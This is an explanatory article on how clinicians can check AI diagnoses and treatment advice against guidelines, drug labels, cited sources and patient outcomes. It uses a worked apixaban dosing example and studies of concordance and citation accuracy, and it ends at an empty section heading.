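# How Clinicians Can Check AI Diagnoses and Treatment Advice

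## Why it is hard to know whether medical AI advice was right

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists now routinely ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems clinical questions, and the answers affect which tests, diagnoses and drugs patients get. An AI suggestion is any diagnosis, test, treatment or dose that an AI system proposes for a patient. The clinician has to accept, change or reject it, often within minutes and with little insight into how the system arrived at it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a shift from making decisions to reviewing a machine's output as the "final filter". To review a suggestion, the clinician needs a standard to compare it with, and for much medical advice it is unclear what that standard would be.

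### What the systems produce

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care*, a review of tools for back and neck problems, sorts clinical AI into general-purpose chatbots, specialised decision-support systems, and models built for a single imaging or prediction task. These tools produce different kinds of output. An imaging model marks findings on a scan, such as a possible lung cancer on a chest radiograph. A predictive model turns vital signs and laboratory results into a risk score, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, answers plain-language questions in prose.

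The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools, according to BABL AI's *Clinical AI Enters a New Phase, Stanford–Harvard Report Finds* (2026). But the FDA does not regulate the LLMs that companies sell to doctors for clinical questions, as Palmer reported in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (2026).

Most of those clinical LLMs use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of guidelines, journal articles and expert summaries for passages that match the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages and attaches evidence links, which are citations or quotations that let the reader inspect the source. OpenEvidence is the best-known product of this kind in the United States. It supplies sources with every answer, and its chief executive prefers to call it a search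 engine, according to Martyniuk and McNeil's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a product review by a librarian and a library assistant at the University of Toronto. With any of these products, the search can return the wrong passage, the model can misstate a good one, or it can accurately report research done in people unlike the patient.

### Why a treatment choice is harder to verify than a diagnosis

A diagnosis is a claim about a patient's current condition. A biopsy, for example, can usually show whether she has lung cancer. The test, follow-up or expert panel that researchers treat as the right answer when they measure diagnostic accuracy is called the reference standard. Even for diagnosis, it is often available only for patients the model flags. When a model flags a shadow on the lung, a biopsy shows whether the flag was correct. But nobody does a biopsy when the model flags nothing, so a missed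 cancer is found months later or at another hospital.

Risk scores are harder to check because one patient's outcome can't show whether the score was right. If a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 30%, that estimate could be correct whether or not she develops it. The score can only be tested on a group, where about 30 of every 100 patients with that score should develop sepsis. Treatment complicates the check further. If nurses respond to an alert with early antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false, or it may have prompted treatment that saved her.

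That last difficulty affects every treatment choice. Write Y₁ for what will happen to a patient if she takes a drug, and Y₀ for what will happen if she goes without. The effect of the drug on her is the difference, Y₁ − Y₀. If she takes it, her doctor sees Y₁ and never sees Y₀. The missing half is the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to the same patient under the decision that her doctor did not take. Waiting longer will not reveal it, and neither will better records. Nor can the doctor simply look at other patients who went without the drug, because of confounding by indication: the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome. (Doctors may withhold a risky drug from frail patients, who would have done worse anyway.)

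It is also hard to judge from a patient's outcome whether advice was right. The best advice available at the time can still be followed by disaster, while careless advice often does no harm. A doctor writing a prescription can only ask whether current knowledge supports it. Some treatment errors are nevertheless checkable, meaning that a clinician could find them with the time, skill and records at hand. Examples include a dose ten times too high and a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy.

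Doctors use the term "management reasoning" for choosing among treatments, from picking an antibiotic to planning end-of-life care. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* describes tests in which o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that is weaker than newer ones, did better on such tasks than humans using conventional aids such as web search. But a written test case has no patient whose later course could confirm the choice, so the score measures agreement with whoever wrote the marking scheme.

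### What clinicians ask, and how far from their own field

All this matters more because clinicians mostly use AI for purposes other than diagnosis, at least on OpenEvidence. A study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, published in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026, covered 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who put roughly 271 million questions to the platform in the two and a half years from January 2024. The number of clinicians using it each month grew from 355 at the start to 703,265 by June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The average number of questions per active user also rose, from 18 a month to almost 40, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026).

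OpenEvidence has a stake in these figures. Three of the study's authors work for the company, and the JAMA Network, which publishes the journal, licenses content to the platform, as Jeannot points out in *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss physicians. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the work, with federal funding. These ties are a reason to be careful about treating the counts as a sign of quality, but they don't make the counts themselves doubtful, since such counts exist almost nowhere except in a company's own logs.

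To find out what the questions were about, the team had an LLM classify them by purpose and topic. The published shares rest on 38.8 million classified questions:

| Purpose of physicians' questions | Share |
|---|---|
| Treatment and management | 33.1% |
| Drug information | 14.1% |
| Diagnosis | 13.9% |

Treatment questions outnumber diagnostic ones by more than two to one, and together with drug information questions they make up 47% of the total. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a small survey of hospital doctors at one institution, 31 of the 36 who used AI used it for lists of possible diagnoses, and the same number used it for management options. Both results can be true, since nearly every doctor may use AI for diagnosis now and then but ask about treatment far more often.

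Clinicians also often asked about specialties other than their own. Nonalgorithmic reports that such questions ranged from 35% of the total in the specialty with the lowest share to 88% in emergency medicine, which had the highest. The emergency medicine figure may partly reflect how questions were categorized, because emergency physicians treat hearts, lungs and broken bones, and a question about any of them can be counted under another specialty. In Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Jena, the study's corresponding author, named the frequency of questions outside clinicians' own specialties as one of its two main findings, along with the number of physicians involved. People sensibly ask for advice where they know least, but that is also where they are least likely to notice a wrong answer. Physicians within ten years of graduation were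 the heaviest users relative to their share of the workforce.

Patel and colleagues measured neither the accuracy of the answers nor patient outcomes. About 90% of users came back from one month to the next, which shows that they found the tool useful. Retention is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because a confident wrong answer can feel just as useful as a correct one.

### What test scores leave open

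Other researchers have measured accuracy, but their results depend a good deal on the test. An OpenEvidence model called Darwin scored 100% on MedQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, as Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026). In June 2026, a team at NYU Langone Health had found that OpenEvidence and a rival clinical product did worse than general models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on three sets of questions. Within weeks, physicians in another study rated OpenEvidence above three general LLMs on more than 600 questions that OpenEvidence had supplied. Jean Feng, who led the later study, told Palmer that the choice of questions and the scoring method might explain the disagreement.

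NOHARM, a safety test from the ARISE research network of Stanford and Harvard-affiliated researchers, is more useful for a working clinician. It uses real questions that doctors had sent to specialists and scores answers by the harm they could do. Four clinical LLMs made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general LLMs. In most of the severe errors, the answer left out something critical.

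The clinical products' error rates are low, but an average rate can't show a clinician which answers are wrong. Physicians on OpenEvidence ask about 37 questions in a month of active use. If the NOHARM rates applied to all of them, each physician would see one or two severe errors a month. The true figure is probably lower, since many everyday questions are simple look-ups and the test cases were hard enough to send to a specialist. Clinicians also can't identify the bad answers by their appearance, because they have the same clean formatting as the good ones.

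Some errors in medical AI advice are easier to catch than others. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes errors that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found in OpenEvidence. The tool gave a dangerously high dose for a heart medication, and it answered a question about managing miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply. A pharmacist could catch the wrong dose by looking it up. The inapplicable research is harder to catch, because the papers exist and the summary may be accurate. The school published its account on September 8, 2026, the day OpenEvidence announced new models and Bruce reported the perfect MedQA score. The errors therefore come from older versions, and newer ones may not repeat them.

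### One patient, two suggestions

Consider an invented patient, a woman of 78 who weighs 58 kg. She has atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting properly. Her blood creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, and her level is high for a woman, which points to weakened kidneys. Last year she had a brain haemorrhage, and her doctors stopped her anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood slower to clot. Her family doctor now asks an AI system what to do. The answer contains two suggestions:

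- (a) restart the anticoagulant apixaban;
- (b) give 5 mg twice daily.

In atrial fibrillation, blood can pool in the heart and form a clot. If the clot travels to the brain and blocks an artery, it causes an ischaemic stroke. Apixaban makes such a stroke less likely by blocking factor Xa, an enzyme the body needs to form clots. It also makes bleeding more likely and harder to stop. If the patient has already bled into the brain, the bleed doctors fear most is another one there. Either the stroke or the brain bleed could kill her or leave her disabled.

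The dose also affects this balance. Too much apixaban raises her risk of bleeding, while too little may leave her at risk of a stroke and still at some risk of bleeding. Her kidneys remove roughly a quarter of the drug, and her age and weight also affect how much stays in her blood, so the numbers in her record help in assessing suggestion (b). They help much less with suggestion (a), which depends on how her risk of a clot compares with her risk of a second haemorrhage. Comparing those risks takes knowledge of both cardiology and neurology, and her family doctor is not a specialist in either.

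### Four ways to check

Her doctor has four checks available. The times below are rough and vary with the case.

| Check | What it compares the suggestion with | When the result comes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guideline | What a named guideline recommends for a patient like this one | Minutes |
| Linked sources | What the cited paper or document states | Minutes to an hour or more |
| Second read | Another clinician's or AI system's judgement of the same case | Seconds from an AI system, hours to weeks from a specialist |
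| Patient outcome | What happened to the patient afterwards | Days to years |

Guideline concordance is agreement between a suggestion and the guideline's recommendation for the patient. Reading the linked sources tests claim support, which is whether a source states what the AI system's answer attributes to it. According to Jeannot, the editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* study warned that a reference doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation or a fit with the patient, so a doctor who finds the claim in the paper still has to check whether the paper is about people like her patient. Reading the sources is especially weak at catching omissions, because a recommendation missing from the answer has no link to click on.

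In a second read, a colleague or another AI system assesses the same case. This can catch an omission unless the second reader misses the same thing.

Only the last check measures the patient outcome, such as recovery, stroke or death. The outcome is known only after the decision, and for the 78-year-old woman it will show only the result of the option chosen. Hospitals and researchers therefore often use process measures instead, which record what clinicians did, such as whether they prescribed the correct dose. These are quicker to collect, but a correct prescription doesn't guarantee that the patient's health will improve.

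A doctor who makes time can check the guideline and the sources and get a second read before prescribing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should have led the person to reject it, works against this. AHRQ notes that this bias grows under time pressure and heavy workload, which is also when a quick answer from an AI system is most welcome.

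## Comparing the advice with clinical guidelines

In a clinical guideline, a medical society or public body recommends how doctors should manage a condition. A doctor learns more from looking one up when it gives a definite instruction for patients like hers and good evidence supports that instruction. Guideline panels grade their recommendations partly so that readers can judge the evidence.

### How a recommendation gets its grade

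A guideline panel begins with a narrow question, such as whether lowering blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage prevents death or disability. Reviewers collect relevant studies and pool the results where they can. The panel then weighs the benefits against the harms and cost, considers what patients tend to want, and words its recommendation accordingly.

Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high, while evidence from observational studies, in which doctors choose treatments as usual, starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, contradict one another, are too small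 or don't closely match the question, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can also raise it, for instance when an effect is very large. A strong recommendation means that nearly all the patients it covers should get the treatment, while a conditional (or weak) one means that the right choice differs from patient to patient.

American heart guidelines give each recommendation a class and a level instead. Class 1 means that doctors should give the treatment, class 2a that it is reasonable, class 2b that they may consider it, and class 3 that it doesn't help or causes harm. The level describes the evidence, from A (high-quality evidence, usually from more than one randomised trial) through B to C, which covers limited data (C-LD) and expert opinion (C-EO).

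Experts can agree unanimously on advice even when the evidence for it is weak. The panel for the European Stroke Organisation's (2026) brain haemorrhage guideline rated the evidence on lowering blood pressure as low quality and made no recommendation for or against it, except that doctors should enrol patients in trials. In a separate consensus statement, all 15 voting experts suggested bringing systolic pressure below 140 mmHg within six hours for smaller bleeds. An AI answer that gives the 140 mmHg target without the evidence grade would match the guideline but still leave the doctor overconfident.

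### Checking one suggestion

For a single patient, the check has four steps:

1. Find the current guideline, and note who published it, when, and for which country.
2. Match the patient to the conditions of the recommendation, such as age, disease stage, kidney function and earlier treatment.
3. Compare the action, including dose and timing, and look for anything in the guideline that the AI system's answer leaves out.
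4. If the suggestion departs from the guideline, decide whether something about the patient justifies this, and write the reason in her record.

The third step can catch omissions. The second is easy to get wrong, as the apixaban dose for the 78-year-old woman shows.

For doses, the document to check is usually the drug's label, meaning the prescribing information that the regulator has approved. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban gives 5 mg twice daily as the dose for most patients with atrial fibrillation unrelated to valve disease. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria:

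| Criterion | Patient | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | 78 | No |
| Weight 60 kg or less | 58 kg | Yes |
| Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.6 mg/dL | Yes |

She meets two, so suggestion (b) is wrong. If she takes apixaban at all, her dose should be 2.5 mg twice daily. A doctor who remembered only the age limit would have accepted the 5 mg dose. Units can also cause mistakes. The Australian label, on the Medicines Australia site, has the same rule but gives the creatinine limit as 133 µmol/L, and her result in those units is about 141. Her doctor also needs a list of her other medicines because, according to the US label, the 2.5 mg dose should not be combined with certain drugs that raise apixaban levels, such as the antifungal ketoconazole.

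### Concordance and chance

The wrong answer here was the right one for most patients. A system that answered "5 mg" every time would therefore do well in a test on ordinary patients with atrial fibrillation, and the same problem affects much of the research on AI and guidelines. Researchers usually report concordance, the share of cases in which the advice matches the guideline:

concordance = matching cases ÷ all cases

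If 80% of the cases call for the same regimen, a system that always recommends that regimen scores 80% without using any information about the patients.

In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a 2026 study of cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, the hospital's specialists chose chemotherapy in 77 of 107 decisions (72%). The LLMs agreed with the specialists in roughly 60% to 70% of cases, so answering "chemotherapy" every time would have matched them slightly more often.

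Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

pₑ is calculated by multiplying, for each possible answer, the share of cases in which the AI system gave it by the share in which the guideline or the doctors did, then adding the products. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For the system that always names the 80% regimen, pₑ is (1 × 0.8) + (0 × 0.2) = 0.8. Its observed agreement is also 0.8, so κ is 0.

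Kappa can also show that a mediocre-looking score hides some skill. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, tested three LLMs on 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that may burst. They compared the answers with the decisions of a specialist team, which had chosen to observe 49 of the patients (73.1%) and treat 18. When the researchers wrote the cases as clinical notes, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the team in 73.1% of them, exactly what "always observe" would score. But Gemini recommended observation for only 35 patients and treatment for 32, so chance agreement was much lower:

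pₑ = (35/67 × 49/67) + (32/67 × 18/67) ≈ 0.51

κ = (0.731 − 0.510) ÷ (1 − 0.510) ≈ 0.45

The totals imply that Gemini identified 16 of the 18 patients whom the team wanted to treat, and recommended treatment for another 16 whom the team would have observed. A rule of always observing would have missed all 18. A clinician would want to know about both kinds of error, but neither concordance nor κ separates them, which can be dangerous. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* describes a pancreatic cancer study by Mergen and colleagues in which an LLM was right in 78.6% of cases but identified none of the patients who needed chemotherapy before surgery.

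Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the ratings fall in the same place, because chance agreement is then so high that a few differences can pull κ towards zero. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (Zhai, Bar and colleagues, 2025), three specialists rated AI answers to 50 questions about myeloma, a blood cancer. For the top-scoring system, HopeAI, the average κ between the specialists on accuracy was 0.04, partly because most ratings clustered near the top of the scale. (One of the study's authors works for HopeAI's maker.) But some of the disagreement was real, since the specialists' accuracy scores for HopeAI differed by more than one point on a four-point scale for 16 of the 50 questions.

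### What counts as a match

Guidelines often list several acceptable treatments, so researchers have to decide whether an acceptable alternative counts as a match. Their choice can change the score a great deal. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, covers two versions of a lung cancer system. When only exact matches with the treatments patients had received counted, the version that followed guideline rules scored 57% and the version that estimated probabilities scored 27%. When partial matches also counted, they scored 79% and 76%.

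Asking coarser questions similarly raises agreement. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* cites a study in which Birsin and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 on 179 patients with stage II colon cancer. Its agreement with the specialists was 70.4% (κ 0.54) on the full range of options, but 91.1% (κ 0.72) when the choice was only between chemotherapy and observation.

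Counting any treatment the guideline lists as correct is often fair, because a doctor who picks the second drug on the list has followed the guideline. But it also makes a guess more likely to match. If three of four possible treatments are acceptable, a random choice will match 75% of the time.

Researchers must also decide how to score answers that give no definite recommendation. The highest concordance in the aneurysm study, 80.0%, came from Claude Opus 4.6 when the prompt was written in the voice of a patient worried about leaving the aneurysm untreated. Narayan and colleagues excluded the seven cases in which Claude gave no definite recommendation. If those cases count as misses, concordance falls to 48 of 67, or 72%.

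*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* used a more informative method. Two senior specialists classified each answer as full agreement, partial but clinically acceptable agreement, or disagreement, and separately rated its safety. This distinguishes a harmless difference in the order of treatments from a dangerous one.

### Watson for Oncology

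The largest body of older research is on Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that predates today's chatbots. It drew on American cancer guidelines and the expertise of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It labelled each treatment "recommended", "for consideration" or "not recommended". Researchers compared its advice with the decisions of tumour boards, meetings where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a patient's treatment. The 2026 review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found 26 such studies from five countries, with concordance ranging from 23.2% to 95.8%.

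*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from several countries, including these:

| Country | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96.4% |
| Thailand | 76% | 91% |
| China | 79% | 96.9% |

In Thailand the differences often came from regional guidelines, and in China mainly from cost. The type of cancer mattered at least as much as the country. In the retrospective part of a Thai study of 590 cases, concordance ranged from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer. Scoring rules also raised Watson's concordance. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021), which pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients, counted a treatment as agreement even if Watson listed it only "for consideration".

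A low score in these studies didn't necessarily mean bad advice. If a board chose a cheaper drug because the patient couldn't pay for the one in the American guideline, Watson lost a point for advice that New York doctors would have endorsed. That advice was still no use to the patient. Today's chatbots may have a similar bias. *AI-Generated Diet and Exercise Recommendations for Cardiovascular Health* found that chatbots' exercise advice leaned towards American heart guidelines over European ones. A doctor outside the United States should check which country's guideline an answer follows.

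### How language models have done

Studies of LLMs have used different standards, so their scores are hard to compare. Of the four main studies here, only *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) scored answers directly against a guideline. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice Guideline–Concordant Treatment* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) used the decisions of a hospital's heart team as its standard, after checking that these didn't depart substantially from the guideline. *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the treatments that liver cancer patients in South Korea had received. The fourth is the aneurysm study.

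| Study | Cases | Models | Standard | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krollmann and colleagues | 30 stomach, bowel and pancreatic cancers, after surgery | GPT-5.4 | German guidelines | 70% |
| Narayan and colleagues | 67 brain aneurysms | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro | Specialist team | 72–80%, κ 0.34–0.51 |
| Roeschl and colleagues | 80 narrowed aortic valves | Nine, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | Heart team | κ −0.47 to 0.22 from original reports; up to 0.63 with summaries and guideline text |
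| Yang and colleagues | 13,614 liver cancers | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 | Treatment received | 27–33% |

All these models are older than the best ones now available, which would probably score higher. The studies are still useful for showing where disagreements arise.

In the heart valve study, the models had to choose between open surgery and a new valve delivered through a catheter. They did badly when working from the original discharge letters and scan reports. Adding a summary of the guideline made little difference for most of them, but replacing the reports with short case summaries written by physicians helped a lot. So finding the relevant facts about the patient was a much bigger problem for the models than knowing the guideline. A clinician who pastes a long record into a chatbot should therefore check which facts the answer relies on. A simple flowchart programmed from the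 guideline did better than every LLM on the original reports and about as well as the best of them on the summaries, but someone had to extract the patient's data for it first.

Krollmann and colleagues ran each cancer case through GPT-5.4 three times and took the majority answer, which fully matched the guideline in 21 of 30 cases (70%). In another four, the model chose the right main treatment but differed on a detail such as the type or length of chemotherapy. Counting these as matches would raise agreement to 83%. (The study also reports κ values, but they were calculated with almost no allowance for chance agreement, so they add nothing to the percentages.) The model matched the guideline in all ten stage I cancers but only five of ten at stage II, where chemotherapy after surgery is often optional. The researchers tested each case against German, European and American guidelines, and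 all three runs agreed in only 61 of the 90 combinations of case and guideline.

The hospital's tumour board also matched the German guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases. The board and the model both matched in 17 cases, only the model in four, only the board in four, and neither in five. The model made a major departure from the guideline in only one case where the board had followed it fully. With 30 patients from one hospital, the tie at 70% could easily be luck, but it shows that 100% is the wrong benchmark. Individual clinicians may match guidelines less often than boards. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study of written cases from Kenya, raters gave clinicians an average of 2.86 for alignment with guidelines and LLMs between 4.25 and 4.72.

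#### When the AI system already has the guideline

GPT-5.4 had the guideline documents loaded when it answered the cancer cases, and the liver cancer researchers also gave their models the guidelines. These tests measure how well a model applies a guideline to a patient. They can't show that the guideline is right, because a model that copied an error from it would be marked correct.

Comparing advice with guidelines is also circular when the tool searched those guidelines before answering. Finding a suggestion in the guideline it came from confirms that the tool copied it correctly, but adds no independent support. The wording of any quotation needs a separate check. The comparison is still worth making because GPT-5.4, when given the text of the guidelines, departed from them in 30% of cases. For independent support, the doctor could consult a guideline from another medical society, provided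 that its panel reviewed the evidence itself.

#### When a departure is good care

Tumour boards depart from guidelines for reasons that may not appear in a case summary, such as the patient being too frail for chemotherapy, having another serious illness or not wanting the treatment. Krollmann and colleagues therefore argue that a mismatch shouldn't automatically count as an error. That is plausible, but they didn't follow the patients to see whether the board's departures turned out well.

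The liver cancer study compared death rates after adjusting for known differences between the groups. Patients whose treatment happened to match GPT-4o's recommendation died at a rate 26% lower than the others in early disease, but 65% higher in advanced disease. In advanced disease, doctors tended to choose treatment aimed directly at the tumour, instead of the drug therapy that guidelines recommend, for patients whose livers still worked well. Those patients would probably have lived longer anyway. The adjustment may not have removed this bias, known as confounding by indication, so the result does not establish that doctors were right to depart from the guideline in advanced cases.

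The argument for departing from guidelines can also be used to excuse any mistake. A departure deserves the benefit of the doubt when the doctor can name a fact about the patient that changes the balance of benefit and harm, and an AI system's confident tone is not such a fact. For example, a weight of 58 kg and a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL justify departing from the usual apixaban dose.

### Where guidelines fall short

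Guidelines go out of date. The German bowel cancer guideline of January 2019 was not replaced until September 2025. This was partway through the period Krollmann and colleagues studied, so they had to score patients against different versions depending on the date. New drugs can arrive much faster than that, and Zhai and colleagues say that myeloma guidelines may lag behind the evidence. When an AI suggestion conflicts with an old guideline, the AI may have newer information.

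Guidelines also conflict with one another. The systematic review that covered the lung cancer system also describes a study by Lin and colleagues, which compared one breast cancer team's decisions with European and American guidelines. Under one way of coding the data, when the team recommended chemotherapy, the American guideline did too for 97% of patients and the European one for 55%. When the team did not recommend it, the American guideline agreed in 12% of cases and the European one in 78%. A doctor checking an AI suggestion could therefore find that it matches one guideline but not the other.

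Many guideline recommendations rest on limited evidence, even for heart disease, one of the best-studied fields in medicine. In a 2019 *JAMA* paper, Fanaroff and colleagues found that level A evidence, the highest grade, supported 8.5% of 2,930 recommendations in then-current American guidelines and 14.2% of 3,399 in European ones. When AI advice matches a recommendation without level A evidence, the AI system and the guideline panel may only have made the same reasonable guess.

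Most guidelines deal with one disease at a time, but many older patients have several. In a 2005 *JAMA* paper, Boyd and colleagues applied the relevant guidelines to an invented 79-year-old woman with five common conditions, including diabetes and osteoporosis, and ended up prescribing 12 drugs. Each prescription followed a guideline, but nobody had tested the 12 drugs together. AI systems also seem to do worse with such patients. In the study of 179 colon cancers, ChatGPT-5's advice matched the specialists' less often when patients were elderly and frail and had several risk factors.

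### Should she restart apixaban?

Several of these problems apply to suggestion (a), to restart the anticoagulant. The label rules out apixaban during active bleeding, but the patient's haemorrhage was last year, so the label neither forbids nor recommends restarting it.

The 2023 American atrial fibrillation guideline, as reproduced in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, puts resuming an anticoagulant four to eight weeks after a brain haemorrhage in class 2b, with level C-LD evidence, which means doctors may consider it on the basis of limited data. For patients with a very high risk of clots, such as those with a mechanical heart valve, resuming after one to two weeks is class 2a. *Cardioembolic Stroke*, a review article, cites American stroke guidelines that suggest considering it after seven to eight weeks, a European guide that recommends waiting at least four weeks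 for selected patients, and Japanese guidelines that give no time. This patient is long past all of these periods, and her doctor needs to know whether to restart at all. Because the 2023 guideline says only that doctors may consider restarting, an AI system could advise either choice and still be consistent with it.

Newer evidence has also arrived since 2023. ENRICH-AF, a trial of 948 patients with atrial fibrillation and an earlier brain haemorrhage, assigned them at random to the anticoagulant edoxaban or to no anticoagulant. AlphaGalileo's *Safer stroke prevention strategies are needed for patients with atrial fibrillation* (2026), which carries the European Society of Cardiology's announcement of August 29, 2026, gives the results after an average of 28 months:

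| Outcome | Edoxaban | No anticoagulant |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke of either kind, or a clot elsewhere in the body | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Major bleeding | 11.6% | 5.2% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. Edoxaban prevented ischaemic strokes, but haemorrhagic strokes were almost three times as common with it, which cancelled out the benefit. The trial's leader, Ashkan Shoamanesh, concluded that the results don't support giving edoxaban to such patients without selecting them individually.

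That makes suggestion (a) look weaker than the 2023 guideline alone would, but it doesn't prove it wrong. Apixaban blocks the same clotting enzyme as edoxaban but is a different drug, and ASPIRE, a trial comparing apixaban with aspirin in patients like her, is still running. The site of her haemorrhage also matters, because in 2023 safety concerns led ENRICH-AF to stop enrolling patients who had bled in the outer parts of the brain. If her doctor didn't tell the AI system where the bleed was, it could not have taken that into account.

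## Checking that a cited source says what the AI claims

The 2023 heart guideline leaves open whether the 78-year-old woman should restart apixaban, so her doctor has good reason to look at the research behind the AI system's advice. If the answer includes links to studies, the doctor can open one in seconds, but that only shows that a page exists at that address.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three easily confused questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A doctor can judge adequacy, including whether a study fits the patient, only after confirming that the study contains what the AI system attributed to it.

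### The check in order

1. Confirm that the source exists, for example by searching for its title in PubMed, the US government's free index of medical papers.
2. Confirm that the link leads to that source, by comparing the title, authors and year on the page with those in the answer.
3. Find the relevant passage. Searching the document for a number or drug name from the claim is usually quickest. If the abstract doesn't contain it, the full text may.
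4. Compare the passage with every part of the claim, including the drug, dose, timing, type of patient, size of the effect and strength of the recommendation.

Looking for a passage is of little use until the doctor has confirmed that the right paper is open. Comparing the passage with the AI's claim takes the most skill, because one sentence of medical advice can contain four or five separate facts and the passage may cover only three of them. A doctor without time to check everything can start with the fact that would change the prescription.

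A faulty link doesn't prove that the claim is false. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, has a category for links that lead to a different source from the one named, but one that still contains the information. It has another for real sources that lack the information. This second fault is more serious and takes longer to find.

Some citations are too vague to check. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested chatbots on questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Of the 40 citations Gemini 2.5 Pro gave, 34 named a guideline only in general terms, with no details to look up. A doctor who gets a citation like that can ask for the title, year and section.

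### From invented papers to misused ones

A language model that answers without searching writes a reference as it writes any other text, one likely word at a time. The author, journal and year can therefore fit the topic even if the paper doesn't exist. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested models without search on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies. The rate of invented references appeared to vary by topic, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis for further study.

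Retrieval makes invented references less likely, because the software fetches real documents first and the model can copy their titles and addresses. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared the same models with and without a search of clinical guidelines. With the search, the rate of traceable citations that matched a retrieved document rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. The 0% is probably built into the measure, which relied on logs of retrieved documents, since a model without search retrieves none. In the hypospadias study, all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations were real, while DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39 and ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of its 33.

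But the model still writes the sentence that goes with the link. It can merge two passages, fill a gap with something from its training data, or put the link beside the wrong claim. A reader who only checks that the paper exists will miss these errors. OpenEvidence's 47 real citations therefore don't show that its claims matched its sources.

AI tools seem to make some of the older errors again when asked for long reference lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references when researchers asked several tools for up to ten papers on a cardiology topic. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the 11th in the list.

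Shin and colleagues looked at even longer lists in a study from August 2026. They had three models with web search write 270 review articles on cardiology, then checked all 8,050 references, about 30 per article, against PubMed. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), a summary of the study, gives these results:

| Model | References with a problem |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% |
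| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.6% |

In 77% of the errors, the model gave a valid PubMed ID that belonged to a different article. Only 0.6% of the errors were invented papers. Heavily researched topics did not have significantly fewer errors than obscure ones.

Yesil Science describes the problem as real papers cited for claims they never made. A wrong PubMed number is a narrower fault, because the intended paper may exist under another number and support the claim. When a link opens an unrelated paper, it is worth searching for the cited title.

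### How often sources support the claims

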